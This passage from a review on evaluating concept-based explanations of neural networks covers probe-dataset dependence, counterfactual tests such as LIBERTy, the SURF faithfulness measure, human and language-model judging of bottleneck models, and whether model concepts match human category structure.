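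An autoencoder can lose points even when it has learned a concept that people would recognise, either because the labels are more specific than the concept or because a label is wrong. Most of the birds that activated the features for "orange upperparts", for example, were orange underneath instead, so the features had apparently picked up the colour but not its position. For "striped breast", one bird that looked striped had the wrong label.

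### The same model with a different probe dataset

Researchers who use TCAV or Network Dissection have usually taken whichever probe dataset had suitable labels. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues tested how much this choice matters in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023). They explained one network, which sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, using each of two datasets with labelled objects and parts, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images).

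The first method, a simple one, predicts the network's answer from the labelled concepts in each picture. The most important concepts for "hockey arena" were a grandstand, a goal, an ice rink and a scoreboard with ADE20k, but a plaything and a road with Pascal. For "cornfield", they were field, plant, sky and streetlight with ADE20k, and tyre, sky, dog, water and signboard with Pascal.

Network Dissection had the same problem. It gave very different names to 60 of the 123 units labelled with both ADE20k and Pascal. One unit was labelled a pool table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal. The fact that a unit can respond to more than one thing doesn't fully explain these differences, because the name from one dataset usually scored below the method's threshold of 0.04 on the other.

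For TCAV, the researchers learned a direction for each of 32 concepts from each dataset, then compared the directions for the same concept. The average similarity was below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular directions. Yet the classifiers detected most of the concepts well in their own datasets. This is possible because a layer has many units, so many different directions can separate the same two groups of pictures. Since a TCAV score depends on the direction, two equally accurate classifiers can give different explanations.

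Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the datasets' contents are responsible. For example, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20k's. The researchers recommend using a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data, though few suitable ones exist.

Later work examines more closely why the directions differ. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) used synthetic images to show that a direction can depend on where the concept appears. Directions for stripes on one side of the image responded differently to stripes on the left and on the right. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that a direction for "dog" raised a network's scores for dog breeds, whichever of several methods was used to find it. However, the TCAV scores depended heavily on the layer, and more training examples helped only slightly with most methods. The paper recommends checking directly whether a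 direction fits the concept, since a classifier's accuracy is not enough to show this.

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes the same dependence on the probe dataset in methods for language models. A model's full training data would cover every concept it could have learned, but searching all of it is impractical. The review proposes that future research develop methods that start with a small dataset and add examples likely to contain new concepts. Until then, the problem remains for anyone using existing methods.

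### Concepts that are harder to learn than the answer

The explanation "bedroom, because there is a bed" suggests that the network detects the bed first. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that this is doubtful if beds are harder to learn than bedrooms. They trained a linear classifier for each concept on the activity of a standard image network, and compared its accuracy with the original network's accuracy on the classes. Their measure, normalised average precision, is higher when a classifier ranks pictures with the concept above those without it, and is adjusted for how common the concept is.

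| Dataset | Median for concepts (%) | Median for classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Objects, parts and textures, used to explain scenes | 7.6 | 37.5 |
| CUB attributes, used to explain bird species | 2.3 | 65.9 |

For each of ten random scene classes, at least one of the five most important concepts in the explanation was harder to learn than the class itself. "Bathroom" scored 43.3, while its five concepts scored from 39.9 for "toilet" down to 9.6 for "screen door".

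The comparison favours the classes, because the network was trained to recognise them, while each concept was detected only by a linear classifier on a network trained for another purpose. A concept may score low because it is hard to detect this way, even if a network trained to find it would do well. The result still matters for TCAV and post-hoc bottleneck models, which also depend on linear classifiers. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class, but add that an easily learned concept may still be the wrong explanation.

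In the autoencoder study, Klotz and colleagues trained a linear classifier for each attribute and treated its score as an upper limit. If an autoencoder matches an attribute poorly but the classifier succeeds, the autoencoder has missed something present in the model's activity. If both fail, the activity may not contain the attribute in a simple form. All the autoencoders scored well below this limit on the bird attributes, and rare attributes were a particular problem. For "purple underparts", none of the four photographs that most activated the matched features showed the attribute.

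### How many concepts can people use?

Network Dissection uses 1,197 labelled concepts, and bottleneck models for CUB often use 112. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested smaller numbers of concepts with 125 people online. Three groups, given 8, 16 or 32 concepts, marked which ones appeared in each of ten photographs. Their answers were then used in an explanation to calculate scores for four kinds of scene. A fourth group saw ten example pictures for each kind of scene and no concepts.

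| Explanation | Concepts present that people recognised (%) | Median time per image (seconds) | Model's answer predicted correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7 | 17.4 | 64.8 |
| 16 concepts | 61.0 | 27.5 | 63.2 |
| 32 concepts | 56.8 | 46.2 | 63.6 |
| Example pictures | – | 11.6 | 60.0 |

With more concepts, people took longer and overlooked more of what was in the picture. The researchers conclude that an explanation should have no more than 32 concepts, but they didn't test recognition with more than 32, and the accuracy of the predictions hardly changed between 8 and 32. The limit is based mostly on participants' stated preferences, since only 6% chose an explanation with 64 concepts. It is a reasonable guideline for a list that someone has to check item by item, but the study did not find a number of concepts beyond which people can't use an explanation.

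### Changing a concept in a text

Comparing explanations with people's labels can't show whether the model uses the labelled concept. One way to find out is to change the concept in the input and see whether the model's answer changes as the explanation predicts.

*CEBaB* (2022) tests explanations on restaurant reviews. People rewrote each review to change one of four concepts, and researchers compared a model's answers for the two versions. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) reports that *CEBaB* showed many popular explanation methods were often no better than a simple comparison of reviews with matching concepts. It also criticises *CEBaB* for using short reviews and few concepts, and for relying on one person's guess at how each review would have read with the concept changed.

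LIBERTy replaces the guess with a set of equations that define how each concept depends on others and on chance. It has three datasets of synthetic text, each with at least eight concepts. In these datasets, a model predicts workplace violence from interviews with nurses, a disease from forum posts about symptoms, and the quality of job applicants from their personal statements.

In the nurse interviews, for example, age and years of experience each have three levels, from 0 to 2, and

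experience = 0.8 × age + a random amount, rounded and kept between 0 and 2.

For example, a nurse in the middle age group (34 to 44) with a random amount of 0.1 gets a result of 0.9, which rounds to 1, or 10 to 19 years of experience. To make the counterfactual, LIBERTy changes the age group to 2 (46 to 55) and keeps the random amount. The result is then 1.7, which rounds to 2, or 20 to 25 years. Other concepts that depend on age or experience, such as seniority, may also change.

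OpenAI's GPT-4o then writes both interviews from the lists of concepts. It receives the same template and the same invented personal details each time, and its settings remove randomness from the writing. The two texts should therefore differ only because of the change in age and its consequences. The model under test reads both, and the real effect of the change is

effect = (answer probabilities for the new text) − (answer probabilities for the original).

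If the probabilities of no violence, verbal violence and physical violence go from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the effect is (+0.1, −0.1, 0). An explanation is faithful if it gives an effect close to this one.

Toker and colleagues tested explanations of five language models. The table gives average scores for five methods. An error of 0 is perfect. The order score is how often a method correctly identifies which of two changes affects an answer more, so 1 is perfect and guessing would give about 0.5.

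| Method | How it estimates the effect | Error | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, with a network trained on the task | Finds similar texts that already have the new value | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching by concepts | Finds texts whose other concepts seem similar | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching by general similarity | Finds texts with a similar overall meaning | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Rewriting | A language model edits the text | 0.55 | 0.49 |
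| Erasure (disease data only) | Removes the concept from the model's internal activity | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Rewriting had been the best method on CEBaB, but here it was no better than guessing at the order. Toker and colleagues explain that people and language models tend to edit as little as possible, so CEBaB rewarded explanations for resembling human edits. An editor who changes a nurse's age might leave the years of experience alone, whereas LIBERTy changes both. The comparison may be slightly unfair to rewriting. Toker and colleagues describe the instructions they used as the best of four versions, but in their results on the job applications, instructions to keep all other concepts fixed had a better order score (0.58 rather than 0.54).

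They also tested a method that combines concept activation vectors with a way of dividing credit among concepts. For one model of the nurse interviews, gender, department and age had the largest real effects, but the method listed gender, race and seniority.

A correct explanation describes how the model behaves, even when the model is wrong about the data. In the job applications, according to the equations, an applicant's age had an average effect of 0.91 on the outcome, but its effect on GPT-4o's answers was only 0.36. A faithful explanation of GPT-4o has to report the smaller effect. For the same reason, it doesn't matter much that the equations simplify the real world.

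LIBERTy's results depend on whether its texts express the intended concepts. Thirteen people checked a sample and could find or infer 94% of the intended values, but only 85% in the job applications. LIBERTy also measures only how a model's answers change with the text, so two models that give the same answers would have the same correct explanation even if they work differently inside.

### Can the explanation reproduce the model's answer?

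Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, instead study methods that find concepts inside the model without labels and give each concept an importance for each answer. They argue that if an explanation is faithful, multiplying each concept's strength by its importance for an answer and adding up the results, as a linear bottleneck model does, should give the model's score for that answer. They turn these estimated scores into probabilities and measure the error as half the sum of the absolute differences from the model's own probabilities. If the model gives three answers probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the explanation gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the error is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.2. The largest possible error is 1.

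They call their measure SURF, and they tested it and two earlier measures on explanations whose quality they already knew. They started with a perfect explanation, which used the model's own final weights, then made the importances random, and finally made the concepts random too.

| Explanation | Error with ICE's measure | Error with ConceptSHAP's measure | Error with SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
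| Random importances | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Random concepts and importances | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.88 |

ICE's measure doesn't use importances, so it could not detect random ones. It rebuilds the model's internal activity from the concepts, and the model then computes its output from the rebuilt activity. ConceptSHAP's measure also trains an extra network with about a million adjustable numbers, and in this version it gave a completely random explanation a higher score than the perfect one. An extra network can do computation that the explanation leaves out and the user never sees.

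Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven methods on a network that recognises objects, using five concepts for each answer. Sparse autoencoders had the lowest error, at 0.20, and the others ranged from 0.38 to 0.93. ICE's explanations led to the same top answer as the network 99% of the time but had an error of 0.63. Agreement on the top answer is weak evidence, because the explanation with random importances also agreed 97.5% of the time.

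SURF is a strict test. Some methods give importances meant to be compared with one another, and these may be on a different scale from the model's scores. But scale is probably not the only problem, because most of the methods also ranked the possible answers very differently from the model. The test covers only the last layer of image models, where a simple sum is the right calculation. In earlier layers, a faithful explanation might need a more complicated calculation.

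These results measure how faithful explanations are to the model. A method could get a perfect SURF score with concepts that match no human label, as the model's own weights do in the first row of the table. An explanation could also use a feature that matches "striped wing" in every photograph and still give it the wrong importance for every species.

SURF can also be used to measure how much explanations improve when they include more concepts, which is useful given the limits that Ramaswamy and colleagues found in people. Kumar and Ahuja repeated the test with increasing numbers of concepts. Four methods barely improved or got worse, and sparse autoencoders improved at first and then fluctuated. Only two related methods, which describe each concept with a group of directions rather than one, improved steadily before levelling off. Kumar and Ahuja suggest choosing the number of concepts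 at which the improvement levels off.

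## Which explanations do people find understandable and useful?

An explanation can match people's labels and reproduce a model's answers without helping the person who reads it. Researchers mainly test whether explanations help by asking people to say which of two they prefer, to recognise and name a concept, or to predict the model's answer. An explanation can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

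### Choosing the better explanation

Concept bottleneck models often use different lists of concepts, so researchers can't compare them by checking every list against the same labels. *CBX-Bench* (Karadag, Oklan and colleagues, 2026) had people compare the models' explanations directly. The explanations came from three models (LF-CBM, VLG-CBM and CBM-Suite) and covered 300 pictures, with 100 each of birds, scenes, and various objects and animals. Each picture gave three pairs of explanations, and three people judged each of the 900 pairs, for a total of 2,700 judgments.

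Each participant saw the picture, its correct class, the two models' answers, and up to five concepts that contributed most to each answer. They chose the more useful explanation or marked the two as equally good or equally bad, both of which counted as a tie.

All three people agreed on only 283 of the 900 comparisons (31.4%). Two out of three agreed on another 508, and 109 had no majority. If everyone had picked one of the four options at random, all three would have agreed about 16% of the time, and at least two about 81%. The actual figures were 31% and 88%. A majority preference in this study is therefore often weak evidence that one explanation is better.

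The participants were mostly students, who may want different things from an explanation than a doctor or a birdwatcher would. They also knew the correct class, unlike people who use a model to identify a bird. They may have marked down some explanations just because the model's answer was wrong, even if the explanation accurately showed how the model went wrong. They didn't have to use the explanations for anything, so the study measured only which ones seemed useful.

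Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, compared a wider range of explanations. Their dataset, PASTA, has 633,000 ratings of explanations from 20 methods, of which 14 produce heatmaps and six use concepts. The 24 raters, all based in India and aged 19 to 37, gave one to five stars on six questions. (The paper also states that each person rated 147 explanations, which would give only about 21,000 ratings.)

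The raters preferred heatmaps to concept-based explanations on five of the six questions. Kazmierczak and colleagues suggest that heatmaps may take less effort to read. But the two kinds of explanation mostly came from different models, so the format may not be the only reason. Across all methods, explanations averaged 3.46 stars for being easy to understand but only 2.83 for matching how the rater would explain the answer. Fifteen of the raters also wrote their own reasons for classifying pictures. They gave slightly higher ratings to concept-based explanations that used words similar to their own.

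To test whether people prefer faithful explanations, Kazmierczak and colleagues altered the parts of each picture that a heatmap marked as important or unimportant and measured how much the model's answer changed. Correlations between this measure of faithfulness and the ratings on the first four questions ranged from −0.05 to 0.11, where 0 means no relation. The measure is imperfect because its results depend on how the pixels are altered, and the researchers could not apply it to the concept bottleneck models. Even so, the ratings give almost no indication of which heatmaps are faithful.

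### A panel of five models

Karadag and colleagues wanted to score new bottleneck models without repeating the human study each time. They used a panel of five small AI models that accept pictures and text: two versions of Qwen3.5, two of Gemma 4 and one of InternVL3.5. Each model rates one explanation at a time from 1 to 9, and the explanation's score is

score = (sum of the five ratings − 5) ÷ 40.

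For example, ratings of 7, 6, 8, 5 and 7 add up to 33 and give a score of 0.70. Scores can range from 0 to 1. A bottleneck model's result on a dataset is its average score over the 100 pictures.

The researchers had also tried showing the panel's models two explanations side by side, as in the human study. Swapping the order of the explanations changed a model's preference in 17% to 33% of comparisons, so the researchers had the models rate each explanation separately.

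The panel's scores agreed with 70.7% of people's clear preferences, compared with 63.3% for the best single model and 50% for a random ranking. When the test included ties, agreement was 56.9% for the panel, 57.5% for the best single model and 34.9% for a random ranking. A single model often gives two explanations the same rating, which counts as a mistake if people preferred one of them. The panel's scores are sums of five ratings, so they tie less often. Some of the panel's advantage on clear preferences therefore probably comes from fewer ties rather than better judgment.

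The 70.7% also covers only the 99 pictures for which people had a clear preference in all three pairs, with 210 agreements out of 297 comparisons. Agreement rose to 83.3% where people were unanimous, but this figure seems to come from only about eight pictures. Karadag and colleagues chose the panel and the nine-point scale because they did best on these same human judgments, so the results are probably a little too favourable. People are also an imperfect standard, since an individual participant agreed with the majority about 80% of the time over all 619 clear preferences, even counting their own vote.

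The table shows the panel's scores alongside each model's accuracy on the full test set. It includes two models, CaBM and V2C-CBM, that were not in the human study.

| Model | Birds: score | Birds: accuracy (%) | Objects: score | Objects: accuracy (%) | Scenes: score | Scenes: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaBM | 0.709 | 76.9 | 0.737 | 75.1 | – | – |
| VLG-CBM | 0.590 | 75.8 | 0.553 | 73.2 | 0.582 | 41.9 |
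| CBM-Suite | 0.491 | 86.7 | 0.550 | 81.6 | 0.605 | 54.6 |
| LF-CBM | 0.486 | 74.3 | 0.500 | 72.0 | 0.596 | 43.7 |
| V2C-CBM | 0.309 | 83.0 | 0.371 | 84.1 | – | – |

The panel's scores measure something other than accuracy, since V2C-CBM was the most accurate model on objects but had the lowest panel score. Some of the score differences are too small to mean much. On scenes, for example, all three models were within one point of each other on the panel's 40-point range.

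The large differences at the top and bottom are harder to trust than they look, because nobody has checked whether people agree with the panel about CaBM or V2C-CBM. Unlike the models in the human study, CaBM captions each picture and takes its concepts from the caption, so language models may rate its explanations highly for reasons that matter less to people. An independent check with people is more important because three of the five people who wrote *CBX-Bench* also helped to create CaBM, and one helped to create CBM-Suite.

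The panel's instructions list "faithfulness" as one thing to consider, but define it as whether the weights look plausible. The panel can't judge more than plausibility, because it sees only the picture, the correct class, the answer and the concepts. Karadag and colleagues acknowledge that a high rank does not prove an explanation is faithful.

### Recognising and naming a concept

When a method discovers concepts without labels, researchers can test whether people see what the examples of each concept have in common.

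In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues ran a study with 41 people and ten classes of pictures, including police vans and golden retrievers. Participants saw a picture with one region highlighted and five candidate concepts from the same class, each shown as a set of example regions. They decided which concept the highlighted region belonged to, and could choose up to three or none. They also marked the concepts they recognised and described each in one or two words.

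The researchers turned the descriptions into lists of numbers that reflect the words' meanings and measured how similar the lists were. Different people should describe a clear concept similarly, and descriptions of distinct concepts within a class should differ.

Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, used the same procedure with 58 people. The table gives both sets of results.

| Study | Method | Correct matches (%) | Concepts recognised (%) | Similarity of descriptions, same concept | Similarity of descriptions, different concepts |
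|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grobrügge and colleagues | HU-MCD | 70.2 | 67.1 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Grobrügge and colleagues | ACE | 42.9 | 45.7 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Grobrügge and colleagues | MCD | 31.2 | 50.3 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Elisha and colleagues | ConEx | 72.1 | 70.5 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Elisha and colleagues | ACE | 58.5 | 49.5 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Elisha and colleagues | MCD | 34.3 | 62.3 | 0.47 | 0.39 |

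In both studies, people recognised more of MCD's concepts than ACE's but matched fewer regions to the right concept. Grobrügge and colleagues found that MCD's concepts for a class were often very similar to one another. Someone might recognise three groups of examples as "fur" but be unable to tell which group a new patch of fur belonged to. When the researchers counted only concepts that a participant had given a description not used for another candidate, MCD's share fell from 50% to 38% and HU-MCD's from 67% to 61%.

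These results don't show whether ConEx is better than HU-MCD, because neither study tested both. Participants matched 43% of ACE's regions correctly in one study and 58% in the other, so the choice of classes or participants probably makes a large difference. Elisha and colleagues also asked people to rate ConEx's sets of concepts out of ten. The averages ranged from 7.9 to 8.5, but it is hard to know how good that is without ratings for another method.

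HU-MCD and ConEx both rely on tools that reflect how people divide up the world. HU-MCD finds image regions with a program trained on object outlines that people had drawn or checked. ConEx starts with phrases from a language model, such as "yellow beak", and looks for them in the pictures. This helps people recognise the concepts, but the network being explained may not divide pictures in the same way. Both papers therefore tested faithfulness separately, by hiding or revealing the concepts in order of importance and measuring how the network's accuracy changed. Both methods generally did at least as well as older ones.

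The matching task gives some evidence about which cases a concept covers, because people have to match a new region to a concept. But they choose from only five concepts in one class, so a question about police vans would not show whether a "wheel" concept also covers clocks and dinner plates.

People may also recognise a concept without accepting it as a good reason. One of HU-MCD's concepts for "tailed frog" was human hands, presumably because many photographs show someone holding the frog. Many people would probably prefer an explanation based on "smooth skin" to one based on "hands", even if the network relied on the hands, and would then miss a fault in the network.

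### Predicting the model's answer

Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, tested whether explanations help a user predict what a model will do. Their users were language models. In one task, the model under study reads a short biography and picks one of ten professions. The test has three phases:

1. The user receives a description of the task and, in some versions, a list of the concepts that matter for each profession. The words "surgery", "operation" and "scalpel" might describe a concept that counts towards "surgeon".
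2. In some versions, the user also studies 20 biographies with the model's answers, and sometimes an explanation of each answer.
3. The user predicts the model's answers for 20 new biographies, without explanations, which could give the answers away.

The score is the share of the model's answers that the user predicts correctly. The model had misclassified half of the 40 biographies, so a user who always chose the person's actual profession would score only 50%.

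The study compared five ways of finding concepts in a model's activity. It also included a version that treated each of the model's units as a concept and a version with no explanation. The table shows the average results with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the user.

| Method | What it treats as a concept | Change in accuracy compared with no explanation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Non-negative matrix factorisation | Building blocks that can be added but not subtracted | +7.6 |
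| Sparse autoencoder | A few active features out of many | +3.9 |
| Independent component analysis | Directions that vary independently | +3.5 |
| The model's own units | Each unit | +2.1 |
| Principal component analysis | Directions that capture the most variation | −1.8 |
| Singular value decomposition | Similar to principal component analysis | −2.8 |

Two of the methods did worse than no explanation. The best method works only when a model's activations are never negative, so its average covers a different set of models than the other methods' averages. On the models where both could be used, it beat the model's own units by only one percentage point.

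The gains came almost entirely from tests that hid the class names, for instance by replacing "surgeon" with "Class_0". With the real names, explanations made no clear difference, and Poché and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o-mini ignored the concepts and classified the texts itself. With hidden names, explanations from the three best methods raised accuracy by about 15 points if the user had seen no examples, and by about 6 points if it had. Some of this gain may have little to do with how the model works, because a user who learns that "scalpel" counts towards Class_0 can guess that the class is "surgeon". Examples with the model's answers would reveal this too.

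A prediction test measures how much an explanation helps the user, which depends partly on its faithfulness to the model. The ranking of methods in this test correlated at 0.28 to 0.46 with their rankings on four measures of how well the concepts preserve the model's activity or output. But an explanation can also help by naming something that usually accompanies the real cause. If a network responds to hands, and hands and frogs nearly always appear together, someone who believes it responds to frogs will still predict most of its answers correctly.

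Good predictions of a model's answers also don't show that its concept covers the same cases as the human one. A user could predict every answer of the model that swaps red and blue without learning that its "blue" means red.

People who can predict a model's answers may still not make better decisions with its help. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) reviews earlier studies and reports that people find concept-based explanations informative and easy to interpret, but that most studies did not measure how well people and models perform together. One study with non-experts found some evidence that interacting with the concepts improves joint performance, especially when the model is fairly inaccurate.

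In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), participants could change a bottleneck model's concepts and see how its answer changed. They made fewer changes over time, which suggests they were learning how the model behaved. Yet they said they gave its predictions little weight, and they seemed to prefer their own intuition. This is a problem if the model is good, but using an explanation to decide to ignore a poor model is sensible.

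### Can models stand in for people?

The main argument for automated judges is scale. Poché and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to test 24,560 combinations of methods, models and settings for about $7. A study with people could cover only a small fraction of these. Automated judges also allow a fixed procedure. The same panel rates every bottleneck model submitted to CBX-Bench, using the same instructions and pictures. Human studies differ in their participants and materials, as the two results for ACE show.

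The main argument against using language models in place of people to test explanations is that their agreement with people is limited or unknown. In *ConSim*, two versions of Google's Gemini ranked the explanation methods in nearly the same order as GPT-4o-mini, but language models may resemble one another more than they resemble people. Poché and colleagues say there is no proof that people would produce the same ranking. A language model can also take in a long list of concepts at once, whereas people overlook many concepts even in a list of 32.

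Kazmierczak and colleagues trained a network on their human ratings to predict how people would rate new explanations. Its predictions correlated with the most common human rating at about 0.50 for whether an explanation matched the rater's own reasoning, but at only 0.25 for how easy it was to understand. For a single rater, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.72, although these are somewhat inflated because each rater helped determine the most common rating.

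They also showed what can happen when an automated judge becomes a target. RISE is a method that makes heatmaps by hiding random parts of a picture and recording the model's confidence in its answer. Kazmierczak and colleagues changed the weight it gives to each pattern of hidden parts to

weight = λ × predicted human rating + (1 − λ) × model's confidence,

where λ is between 0 and 1. A mixture of the two made the heatmaps slightly more precise. With λ set to 1, which ignores the model completely, the heatmaps began to highlight invented regions and leave out others. Developers who tune their models to the CBX-Bench panel could run into the same problem, since nothing in its score depends on how a model reached its answer.

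Poché and colleagues see automated tests as an approximation that can show where a human study would be worth running, not as a replacement for human studies. For CBX-Bench, the obvious first step would be to compare CaBM with the three models that people have already judged.

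## Do concepts inside models have the same structure as human categories?

People can recognise and name a concept in a model, and even predict the model's answers from it, when its structure is quite different from that of their own concept. An explanation that a model answered "animal" because it detected a bird therefore does not show that the model organises birds as people do, with robins as better examples than penguins and all birds within the larger category of animals, though readers will probably assume that it does. To study structure, researchers compare a model's internal activity with data on how people sort, rate and compare the same items.

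### Measuring structure

Most comparisons start from similarity. Researchers usually measure a model's similarity between two words or pictures by comparing the directions of the lists of numbers that represent them (cosine similarity). People can rate similarity directly or choose the odd one out of three pictures. The model's choice is the picture outside the most similar pair. Suppose its similarities are 0.6 for a lizard and a leaf, 0.5 for the lizard and a dog, and 0.2 for the dog and the leaf. The model's choice is then the dog, while most people would presumably choose the leaf.

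To compare category boundaries, researchers have a program sort the items into groups using only the model's numbers. They then measure how well these groups match the human categories with adjusted mutual information (AMI):

AMI = (information shared − amount expected by chance) ÷ (most that could be shared − amount expected by chance).

Adjusted mutual information (AMI) measures how much knowing an item's group helps predict its human category. It is 1 when the groups match the categories perfectly and about 0 when items are sorted at random.

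A model can put every item in the right category and still rank the members of a category differently from people. To test this, researchers compare a ranking of the members by how typical people find them with a ranking by how similar the model's vector for each member is to its vector for the category name. The table shows an invented example.

| Bird | Human rank | Model's similarity to "bird" | Model rank | Difference squared |
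|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 1 | 0.52 | 3 | 4 |
| Sparrow | 2 | 0.61 | 1 | 1 |
| Hawk | 3 | 0.48 | 5 | 4 |
| Chicken | 4 | 0.55 | 2 | 4 |
| Penguin | 5 | 0.50 | 4 | 1 |

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, measures how well the two rankings agree. For n items without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) ÷ (n × (n² − 1)).

The squared differences add up to 14, so ρ = 1 − 84 ÷ 120 = 0.3. ρ ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. With only five birds, about a third of all possible orders would match the human ranking at least this well, so a real test needs many more items.

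Researchers can also check for a hierarchy, with small categories inside larger ones. Two robins should be more alike than a robin and a penguin, which should be more alike than a robin and a chair.

The result of any of these comparisons can depend on which layer is examined. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* (2026) reports that the layer closest to human behaviour varied markedly between networks. It was always the last layer in convolutional networks, an older type, but a middle layer in newer networks trained on pictures with text. A researcher who looks only at the last layer could therefore underestimate how human-like a model's structure is.

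### Boundaries and typicality in language models

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) digitized the results of three classic psychology studies: two by Eleanor Rosch, from 1973 and 1975, and McCloskey and Glucksberg's 1978 study of uncertain category boundaries. Together, the studies provide typicality ratings for 1,049 items in 34 categories. The researchers compared these data with more than 40 language models, which had from 300 million to 72 billion parameters (adjustable numbers).

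They recorded the numbers each model uses to represent a word at the input layer, where these numbers are the same in every sentence. They also recorded them at the later layers, after the model had read the word in a neutral sentence such as "This is a robin."

All the models recovered the human categories better than chance. The average AMI was about 0.45 at the input layer and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. Size made little difference in English. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, as good as or better than models a hundred times larger.

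The score may slightly underestimate the models, because the human lists include doubtful members. "Bat" is on the list of birds and "bandaid" is on the list of clothing, so a model could lose points for putting either word in a more fitting category.

The models did much worse on typicality. At the input layer, ρ was 0.38 for BERT and roughly 0.25 to 0.40 for the models mainly designed to represent text. For most of the models designed to generate text, which include nearly all recent ones, ρ was below 0.15. The layers that separated the categories best generally matched the typicality ratings less well than the input layer did. The match with typicality was also weak when the researchers translated the words into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian.

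These results show that closeness to the category name is a poor guide to human typicality in these models. An explanation based on such distances could therefore put the right items in a category while misrepresenting which of them people find most typical. The models could still store typicality in another form, since the test only measured how close an item's representation is to that of the category name. The models were not asked, for example, whether a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin.

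Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress concepts more efficiently than people do. They score a way of grouping items by adding two quantities:

score = (bits of information the groups give about the items) + (average squared distance from an item to the middle of its group).

A lower score is better. Dividing eight items into two groups of four, for instance, counts as one bit, because knowing the group narrows eight possibilities to four. The groups formed from the models' numbers consistently scored better than the human categories. But the program that formed those groups works by making the second quantity small. Nobody fitted the human categories to the models' numbers in this way, so those categories were likely to score worse regardless of how people store concepts.

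### ConceptARC-100

These tests use familiar words. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) instead studied how models represent new puzzles that share an abstract concept. The original ConceptARC has only ten tasks per concept, too few for a detailed analysis, so the researchers wrote a program that builds tasks from three parts:

- The layout determines what the starting grid contains, such as a hollow yellow rectangle surrounded by red squares.
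- The selector determines which objects change, such as those inside the rectangle.
- The operation determines how they change, for example by turning green.

These examples form a task for "inside and outside". If the selector instead picks the objects above a reference object, the task is for "above and below". Each concept allows only certain combinations of parts.

The resulting benchmark, ConceptARC-100, has 1,600 tasks, 100 for each of the 16 concepts. Each task has three worked examples and ten test grids. A reviewer found inconsistent rules or ambiguous examples in 6.2% of the tasks. The researchers corrected these, and a second review found problems in only four tasks. An annotator who did not know the intended concepts then labelled every task with one of the 16 concepts or "other", and chose the intended concept 96.75% of the time. This is good evidence that someone who has the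 list can recognise the concepts, but it comes from one person and doesn't show that people would sort the tasks this way on their own.

The researchers tested eight models with publicly available weights. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.48% of the test grids, followed by Gemma-4-31B with 58.00% and GPT-OSS-120B with 45.41%. Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one of the ten grids in 93.21% of the tasks, but all ten in only 23.17%.

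If the model had the same 63% chance on every grid, independently of the others, it would have solved all ten in about 1% of the tasks. It did so more often than that, so its successes were concentrated in certain tasks. Still, in about 70% of all tasks it solved some grids and failed others. It may have found a rule that only partly worked, or made mistakes in applying the right one. For 68.88% of the tasks, at least one model solved all ten grids, so the failures are mostly not due to faulty tasks. There are no human scores to compare these figures with.

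Qwen3.5-27B did best on "centre" (83%) and worst on "count" (33%), "same and different" (36%) and "order" (40%). The low score for "count" may be due more to how the answer must be drawn than to counting itself. The model solved 91% of the "count" grids in the original ConceptARC, where the tasks usually show the count as a separate bar, while the new tasks draw it as coloured bars or stripes over the starting grid. Mondorf and colleagues also suspect that the original tasks were in the models' training data, because the models scored higher on them overall even though the new tasks seemed no harder.

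The number of examples can greatly affect accuracy. VARC, a small network trained only on these tasks, solved 17.6% of the test grids with three examples per task. With 24 examples per task, it solved 77.4% of the grids, and it solved all ten grids in 58.3% of the tasks.

To study how the models organise the tasks, Mondorf and colleagues recorded the models' internal activity just after the third worked example. They did this for eight sets of examples per task and averaged the results. They then compared each task's average activity with that of two other tasks, one that shared a label with it and one that did not, and calculated how often the task with the shared label was closer. If the label made no difference, this would happen 50% of the time.

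| Label the tasks share | Qwen3.5-27B, layer 39 (%) | VARC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | 73.4 | 86.2 |
| Concept | 64.5 | 70.8 |
| Layout | 62.5 | 57.1 |
| Selector | 57.7 | 54.8 |

The early layers of Qwen3.5-27B grouped tasks mainly by layout. Grouping by operation became stronger in later layers and peaked at layer 39. A task that recolours objects inside a box therefore tended to be closer to one that recolours objects above a line than to one that removes objects inside a box. The other models analysed showed the same general pattern, with peaks for operation between 68% and 70%.

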